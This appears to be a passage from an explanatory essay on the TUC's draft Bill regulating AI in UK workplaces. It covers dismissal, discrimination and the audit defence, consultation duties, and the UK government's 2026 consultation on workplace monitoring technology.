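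The words "principal reason" may cause trouble for claimants. The company will argue that it dismissed the picker for being slow and that the software only measured the picker's speed. Allen and Masters assume that this argument would fail. In their example, an employer dismisses someone for repeated misconduct after software has issued three warnings, which nobody reviewed although the employee had asked for a review. Allen and Masters treat the dismissal as automatically unfair. To agree, a tribunal would have to accept that the way an employer reached its decision can be the reason for the dismissal. The Bill could say this more clearly.

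She could also apply for interim relief, an order that keeps an employee's job or pay going until the full hearing. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996 she would have only seven days after the dismissal to apply, and would have to persuade the tribunal that she was likely to win. But the company would have 28 days to explain its decision, so she would probably need to apply before she knew what the software had measured.

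### Discrimination and the audit defence

Suppose the picker also suspects that the software marks women down, because the supplier trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, she must first prove facts from which the tribunal could decide, in the absence of any other explanation, that the company discriminated. If she does, the tribunal must find in her favour unless the company shows that it did not discriminate.

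The first stage is hard because the company holds the figures on how men and women score. Tribunals can already draw adverse inferences when an employer withholds relevant documents. The Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Leicester City Council v Parmar*, a race discrimination case. This power does not help if the company has no documents that explain the scores.

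The Bill removes the first stage. Once a claimant alleges that an employer discriminated as a result of relying on an AI system, the tribunal must find against the employer unless it proves that neither it nor the system did so. An employer that cannot prove this still has the audit defence if it meets three conditions:

1. It did not create or modify the system.
2. It audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the value chain, from the collection of training data to the configuration of the product, before using it for high-risk decisions.
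3. It had safeguards in place to remove the risk of discrimination after the audit, including monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

The defence also fails if the employer uses the system for a purpose it did not envisage when acquiring it. The warehouse would lose the defence if it bought the picking scores to plan training and later used them for dismissals.

In one of the drafters' examples, an employer buys a tool to recommend pay, and a woman is paid less than a man. The employer cannot explain the difference, but it wins because it audited the tool, trained the manager who checked the recommendation and monitored the results without finding that women generally earned less. In another, an employer requires managers to record their reasons for dismissals but loses because it never checks that they do so properly.

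CMS recognised that employers may worry about having to prove that an opaque system did not discriminate. The drafters reply that claimants should not lose a case because nobody can see how the system works, and that the audit defence protects careful employers. *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010* (Krupiy, 2024) supports changing the Act, arguing that AI widens existing gaps in its protection.

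Still, an allegation alone seems too little to reverse the burden of proof. A rule could instead make employers disclose results by sex, race and other characteristics, and reverse the burden if these showed a disparity. This would deal with much of the drafters' concern and spare employers some weak claims.

The audit defence is also much easier for some employers to use than for others. A small firm may be unable to inspect a supplier's training data. The Bill doesn't define "modify", so a company that sets its own picking target might lose the defence. An employer that builds its own system cannot use it. Public bodies would therefore lose the defence if they built their own systems by default, as Cantwell-Corn later proposed.

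Claimants may find that nobody has to compensate them, because an employer whose audit defence succeeds does not pay, and the Bill also protects individual employees who relied on the system to any extent. The Bill does not rule out claims against others in the value chain under other parts of the Equality Act, but it does not create the supply-chain liability that the TUC's manifesto had proposed. Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* nevertheless presents the reversed burden as a solution to deciding who is liable when several companies have contributed to a system.

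### Emotion recognition, union data and time off

The Bill bans emotion recognition technology in high-risk decisions that are, or are likely to be, detrimental to a person. The definition covers software that uses biometric data to infer emotions, attention or intentions. The warehouse could not use cameras to mark pickers down for looking distracted, though it might be able to use them to offer extra breaks to people who looked tired. Linklaters notes that breaching the EU Act's ban can lead to a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while under the Bill an affected person would have to bring a tribunal claim for compensation.

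A union could ask for the data about its members that an employer uses, or proposes to use, for any AI decision-making, high-risk or not. The employer would have two months to supply up to a year's data. It would have to anonymise the data unless the members agreed otherwise in writing, and members could opt out. The Bill does not limit this right to recognised unions, so a union with a few members at the warehouse could compare their scores even if the company refused to bargain with it. But if the employer withheld the data, the tribunal could at first only recommend that it comply.

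The right to disconnect would apply whether or not an employer uses AI, but the TUC includes it as protection against AI making work more intense. Employers could not require employees to answer messages or work outside their normal hours, except in a genuine emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement. Employees could claim up to a day's pay for each day of breach, and dismissal for refusing such work would be automatically unfair. CMS called the right "slightly incongruous" in an AI bill. Reed Smith's *AI in the workplace* notes that the right went further than the Labour Party's proposal at the time, under which employers and workers would agree their own policies.

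### Exemptions and enforcement

The Bill would come into force two years after Parliament passed it, to give employers and regulators time to prepare. It would also allow regulatory sandboxes, in which a supplier tests an innovative system for a limited time under the supervision of the Information Commissioner's Office. The supplier would agree a plan with an approved body, and the Bill's provisions would not apply to the extent the plan specified. The Bill sets no minimum protection for staff during a trial and does not require their consent, which is odd given its emphasis on consultation.

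For firms with fewer than 10 employees, ministers could waive or modify the rules on workplace AI risk assessments (WAIRAs), direct consultation, the register, explanations, reconsideration and the union's right to data. The threshold counts only employees, so a delivery firm with nine employees and a hundred riders who are legally workers, not employees, could qualify as a microbusiness.

Regulators could also demand to see WAIRAs and registers, and an employer that refused without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would publish guidance on discrimination every two years, and the conciliation service Acas would write a code explaining the new rights.

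### Is the text ready for Parliament?

The draft Bill is unfinished, although the TUC called it "ready to go" at its launch. It is detailed enough to show how most of the duties would work. According to Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI*, Allen and Masters, who drafted it, said that many people had argued for controls on AI at work but nobody had written the legislation.

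The draft Bill gives the main caps on compensation as "£xx" and leaves ministers to set the figures. Without them, nobody can tell whether skipping a WAIRA would cost an employer more than doing one. For an employer that ignores a tribunal's recommendation, one section sets the cap by reference to the maximum fines in the Data Protection Act 2018, and another leaves it blank. The section on complaints about union consultation refers to the wrong section numbers, so on a literal reading a union could not enforce the new duty. Parliamentary drafters could easily correct the numbering, but the level of compensation is a political decision.

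Coverage is uneven, as the main provisions show:

| Provision | Jobseekers | Workers who are not employees | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, explanation and reconsideration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination rules and emotion recognition ban | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct consultation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consultation through a union or elected representatives | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic unfair dismissal | No | No | Yes |

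The warehouse's casual workers could comment on the WAIRA, but the company would have no duty to consult a union about the software's effects on them. Yet they may have less job security than the employees whose representatives the company would have to consult.

Many duties also apply only as far as is "reasonably practicable", a phrase common in British health and safety law. Some flexibility makes sense. In an example from the notes, a man asks why he has never seen an advertisement for a nursing job, and the employer need not answer because its software chose from among more than a million users. But people whom an algorithm has prevented from seeing an advertisement are among those who most need an explanation, and in such cases the Bill gives them little more than the register.

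The Bill also appears not to cover a decision to cut jobs because AI can do the work. If the warehouse bought picking robots and its managers decided to close 50 posts, AI would be the reason for the redundancies but would not have taken or supported the decision. Only redundancy law would require consultation. The Bill would apply if software chose which pickers to dismiss, and perhaps if it had recommended how many posts to close. In July 2026 the TUC was still asking the government to enact the Bill's provisions. Its separate demand for collective bargaining over new technology would be more likely to cover the robots.

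## The case against new law, and what UK policy has taken up

Neither the Conservative government in office when the TUC published its Bill nor the Labour government that followed has adopted the Bill. Their reasons overlap with those of employers, who mostly accept that careless use of AI does harm. The CIPD told a parliamentary committee that 73% of employees thought monitoring technology would damage trust between workers and employers. The CBI, a large employers' organisation, agreed in *Our response to the TUC's AI at work report* that AI could make life-changing decisions. Felicity Burch, its director of innovation, said it was "crucial that the right legal framework is in place" and urged businesses to engage closely with their staff. Employers and unions therefore disagree mainly about whether Parliament should make such engagement compulsory.

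### Is existing law enough?

In February 2023 the Labour MP Mohammad Yasin asked the Conservative government how it was protecting employees from tracking and covert monitoring. The reply, reproduced in Streetguide's *Employment* (2023), was that the law neither expressly allows nor forbids monitoring at work. Employers must respect the duty of trust and confidence in every employment contract, the European Convention on Human Rights, data protection law and the Equality Act. On this view the law already regulates what an employer does to people, so Parliament needn't write rules for each new tool.

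The objection is stronger because the Bill overlaps with existing law. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that employers must comply with data protection law whatever the government decides about monitoring, and its partner Jade Kowalski says that any new mechanism must align with that law. An employer that plans intrusive monitoring already has to write a data protection impact assessment. Under the Bill it would also have to write a WAIRA, often covering the same software and some of the same risks, and an employer that ignores the first requirement may well ignore the second. In July 2026 the UK government accepted that employers do not always understand existing rules or apply them consistently. Better enforcement of those rules might therefore achieve more than another statute.

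The TUC replies that existing rights mostly help people after the harm is done, and only if they find out what happened. This reply is strongest on consultation, because the government itself says that current duties to consult don't generally cover the routine adoption of workplace technology. Stricter enforcement of those duties would not give the warehouse pickers a say before their employer installs the scoring software. The objectors have the better case on paperwork, since Parliament could widen the existing assessment instead of creating a second one.

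### Regulators and guidance

The Conservatives' second argument was that rigid legislation would hold back innovation and soon be out of date. In their March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, they asked existing regulators to apply five general principles in their own fields, at first without new statutory duties. They kept to this approach in February 2024.

The Labour government makes a similar case for guidance on monitoring, which it could revise as the technology changes and tailor to an office, a warehouse or a call centre. The Information Commissioner's Office published monitoring guidance in October 2023 and is already updating it to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Parliament would find it hard to amend a detailed statute as often.

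But guidance has the least effect on employers who don't want to follow it. The British Retail Consortium (BRC), which represents retailers, concedes in its *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* that guidance would give "rogue employers" little incentive to change. The TUC's Bill tries to combine firm duties with flexible detail, because ministers could amend its definitions and issue guidance on what counts as high-risk. That answers much of the argument about speed, but employers would face some uncertainty while they wait for the guidance.

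### Cost and delay

The most serious practical objection to a duty to consult concerns timing. Monitoring software often arrives through pilots, updates and gradual changes of purpose, whereas redundancy consultation deals with a single event. The UK government warns that employers may not know when the duty begins, and that repeated consultations could become unworkable for both representatives and managers. Small firms may have no human resources staff to run them. A slow process could also deter employers from adopting useful technology, while the government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

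The BRC also thinks a legal duty would be the most burdensome option for employers and that its threshold is unclear. The TUC's Bill partly avoids this problem by requiring consultation before first use and then at least every 12 months, so employers would not necessarily have to consult again after each update. The one-month minimum for consultation is also short compared with the time a large company takes to choose and install a major system, but the same procedure would be a much larger share of the work for a shop with 15 staff that buys a scheduling app.

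The TUC replies that leaving workers out is a barrier to adoption, because managers miss faults and workers distrust the systems. Neither side has measured the effect of a legal duty to consult. The government cites research by Gallup, a polling company, in which business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. But engagement here mainly means how committed people feel to their work, and good results may also make them more committed, so the finding is weak evidence for the effect of compulsory consultation.

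At the Bill's launch in 2024, the TUC warned that Britain risked becoming an "international outlier" while other countries regulated AI at work. The EU has since postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, including employment, to 2 December 2027. The delay makes the warning less urgent but not wrong, because the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work already applies and Britain has no equivalent to the postponed duties.

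### What Parliament and Labour took up, 2023 to 2025

The clearest case of the TUC's influence on a parliamentary text predates its own Bill. On 17 May 2023 the Labour MP Mick Whitley asked the Commons for leave to introduce a bill on AI and workers' rights. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights)* (2023), he praised the TUC's survey of workers and said that the bill drew on recommendations in the TUC's manifesto.

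Many of the bill's provisions match the manifesto's, including prior consultation, human review, the right to disconnect, the tribunal claim over inaccurate data and the reversed burden of proof. The bill would also have added an equality audit to the data protection impact assessment and made employers publish the result. Extending that assessment would have avoided some of the duplication that a separate WAIRA creates.

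The House agreed to the motion without a vote, and Whitley presented the bill with 11 other MPs. He told the House that he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law". The second reading was due on 24 November 2023, but the parliamentary session ended before then and the bill lapsed.

In August 2023 the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee recommended that employers monitor staff through connected devices only after consulting them and getting their consent, according to Computer Weekly's *Workplace monitoring needs worker consent, says select committee*. This goes further than the TUC's Bill, which does not require consent. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, also proposed legislation on surveillance. Personnel Today reported that the IPPR found black workers were 26% more likely to be in jobs with little autonomy, where it expected surveillance to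 grow most, and that 73% were not union members. If so, a duty to consult only recognised unions would miss many of the people most exposed.

Labour then promised, in its plan to Make Work Pay, that proposals to introduce surveillance technology would "at a minimum" be subject to consultation and negotiation, with a view to the agreement of unions or, where there is no union, elected staff representatives. The promise resembles the TUC's 2021 demand for a duty to consult, and several TUC unions are affiliated to Labour, so the TUC probably influenced it. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because the committee and IPPR had reached similar conclusions.

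The promise did not become part of the Employment Rights Act 2025, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Workplace surveillance technologies*. In September 2025 the minister Lord Leong told Parliament that the government had "committed" to making the introduction of monitoring technology subject to consultation and negotiation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). Less than a year later, ministers were still asking whether to intervene.

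Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The TUC complains in its *General Council Report 2026* that the promised AI bill "has not materialised". A law aimed at those developers might have done little for the warehouse pickers anyway, because their employer only buys software.

The TUC got more of what it wanted on copyright. In December 2024 the government favoured letting developers train AI on protected works unless the owners opted out. It no longer intends to weaken copyright protection, which removes a threat to creative workers, whose prior consent the TUC had demanded. The TUC can't claim sole credit, because musicians, authors and publishers also campaigned loudly against the plan. The government's change of position doesn't by itself get creative workers paid or make developers disclose their training data.

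### The consultation on monitoring

The UK government's consultation on workplace monitoring technologies ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. The government defines these as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. The definition includes keystroke logging, GPS in vans, driver-facing cameras and automated performance scores, whether or not they use AI. The government prefers this term to "surveillance technologies", the phrase in Labour's promise, because the tools now do more than observe people.

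Nobody knows how common such monitoring is. The government cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, up from one in five in 2023 research by the Information Commissioner's Office. But the 2023 research seems to have asked workers what they suspected, and managers are more likely to know what their organisation has installed. The rise may therefore be smaller than it looks. Other estimates of monitoring in general range from 20% to 85%, which the government attributes to differences in definition, sector and awareness. A definition that includes attendance systems would probably produce a high figure, and a legal duty using the same definition could apply to an ordinary electronic clocking-in machine.

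The government proposes eight principles for good practice, including a clear purpose, worker engagement, human oversight and regular review. An employer might, for example, try out a system with a group of staff and adjust its thresholds before using it more widely. The government sets out three options for putting the principles into effect, and says that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome".

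The first is a statutory code of practice with supporting guidance. A worker could not bring a claim just because an employer broke the code, but a tribunal could take the breach into account in another claim. If the worker won, and the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code, the tribunal could raise the compensation by up to 25%. The long-serving employee whose doctor's note went missing might benefit, because she could claim unfair dismissal. The picker dismissed after four months would gain nothing unless she won another kind of claim, such as discrimination.

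The second option is a legal duty to consult and negotiate, which would need an Act of Parliament. The third is guidance alone, which is the cheapest and most flexible option but also the easiest to ignore. Ministers express no preference, according to *'Consult first' duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, an article from Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The BRC, which had been in talks with officials since summer 2025, said the government first planned to present the code as its lead proposal. If so, officials once leaned towards an option that would not have delivered Labour's promise, because a code cannot oblige employers to consult.

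### The legal duty and the Bill

The proposed duty is much narrower than the TUC's Bill, though it goes further in a few respects.

| | TUC's Bill | Legal duty in the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that makes or supports a high-risk decision | Monitoring technology, with or without AI; possibly only riskier uses, or only on request |
| Written assessment | WAIRA before use and at least every 12 months | None proposed, though employers might have to supply set information |
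| Who takes part | Employees and workers directly; a union or elected representatives for employees | A union or elected representatives; whether to cover workers is undecided |
| Timing | At least one month before use | "In good time"; any minimum period is undecided |
| Aim | Consultation with a view to agreement | Consultation, and possibly negotiation, with a view to agreement |
| If representatives object | Employer can proceed | Employer can normally proceed; ministers ask about mediation, and about requiring agreement in some high-risk cases |
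| Remedy | Compensation and recommendations from a tribunal | Tribunal enforcement, perhaps with protective awards or suspension of the system |
| Personal explanation and human review | Yes | No |

A protective award is a sum that an employer must pay to affected employees for failing to consult. The law firm BDBF highlighted this sanction in *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies*. The award would penalise the breach of procedure without stopping the employer from using the technology. Suspending the system until the employer has consulted properly would be a stronger remedy, and more useful to staff who want to change how the system works.

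The Bill and the new duty would each cover some systems that the other may not. The warehouse software with a fixed target of 80 items an hour might fall outside the Bill, but it would count as monitoring technology under the new duty. Shift-planning software that relies only on footfall and weather would fall under the Bill but probably not under the new duty, because it uses no information about workers. Neither would clearly cover the decision to replace pickers with robots.

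Platform work is a particular difficulty. The government says a duty would apply most straightforwardly to employees, and that drivers and riders who work through apps may find it hard to elect representatives. It also points out that they already have the data protection safeguards for solely automated decisions. But a duty limited to employees would exclude Uber's drivers, who are classed as workers, and the best British evidence on algorithmic management is about them.

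### How the unions responded

In its response of 28 September 2026, the TUC welcomed the consultation and quoted Labour's promise in full. The consultation's ministerial foreword had left out the words "at a minimum" and a sentence protecting existing collective agreements on surveillance.

The TUC insists on negotiation as well as consultation. Acas defines negotiation as aiming at a documented agreement. The government's lighter version of the duty would only require employers to provide information, invite comments and record how they considered them. An employer could do all this without changing anything. On this point, Labour's promise is stronger than the TUC's own Bill, whose duty to consult does not mention negotiation.

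The TUC cites as evidence a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The sample is large but comes from one union, and the survey predates much of the technology now in question. It supports the claim that many members felt excluded, but it does not measure how much a legal duty would help.

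The Communication Workers Union (CWU) gave examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial services work. The union argued that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence, makes staff more likely to leave, and so costs employers money, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). The government had similarly linked excessive monitoring to lower motivation and higher staff turnover. The CBI asked its members for their views in *Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business* (2026).

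### The TUC's own account of its influence

The TUC told its 2026 Congress that it had made progress, because the government had named "pro-worker AI" as a key theme of its plans for faster adoption. The phrase matches the title of the TUC's 2025 strategy. But the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson had used it in 2023, so the wording alone doesn't show where ministers got it.

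Unions have also taken part in several official bodies, including the AI and Economics Institute, the AI Early Careers Alliance and the Responsible AI Adoption Panel for the public sector. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that any of these bodies changed a policy because of the TUC, which still says that "robust action is now needed". The consultation provides a more specific link, since the government's evidence on monitoring includes a survey by Prospect.

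Some of the TUC's work does not depend on ministers. In the year before Congress it worked with hundreds of representatives and officials, held a forum on collective bargaining over AI and ran a pilot with nine education unions. It also campaigned with the CWU and online safety activists over more than 400 redundancies at TikTok. The TUC believes weak AI adoption and public concern have given it leverage. Its remaining demands include full delivery of the promise on surveillance, collective bargaining over technology and action on dynamic pricing.

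### Who decides now

The Department for Business and Trade launched the consultation, with a foreword by Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Within two weeks the government had reorganised both ministers' departments. Jonathan Reynolds took charge of business and science on 20 July, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). The business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, to which the TUC addressed its response.

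The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves responsibility for AI strategy, along with AI adoption in the public sector, to the Cabinet Office. It also announces an AI taskforce to support the Prime Minister. A duty on employers would therefore need support from both a department that deals with employment rights and a centre of government that wants AI adopted quickly.

The government has promised to publish a reply once it has analysed the responses. On 3 December 2026, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the question as under consideration.
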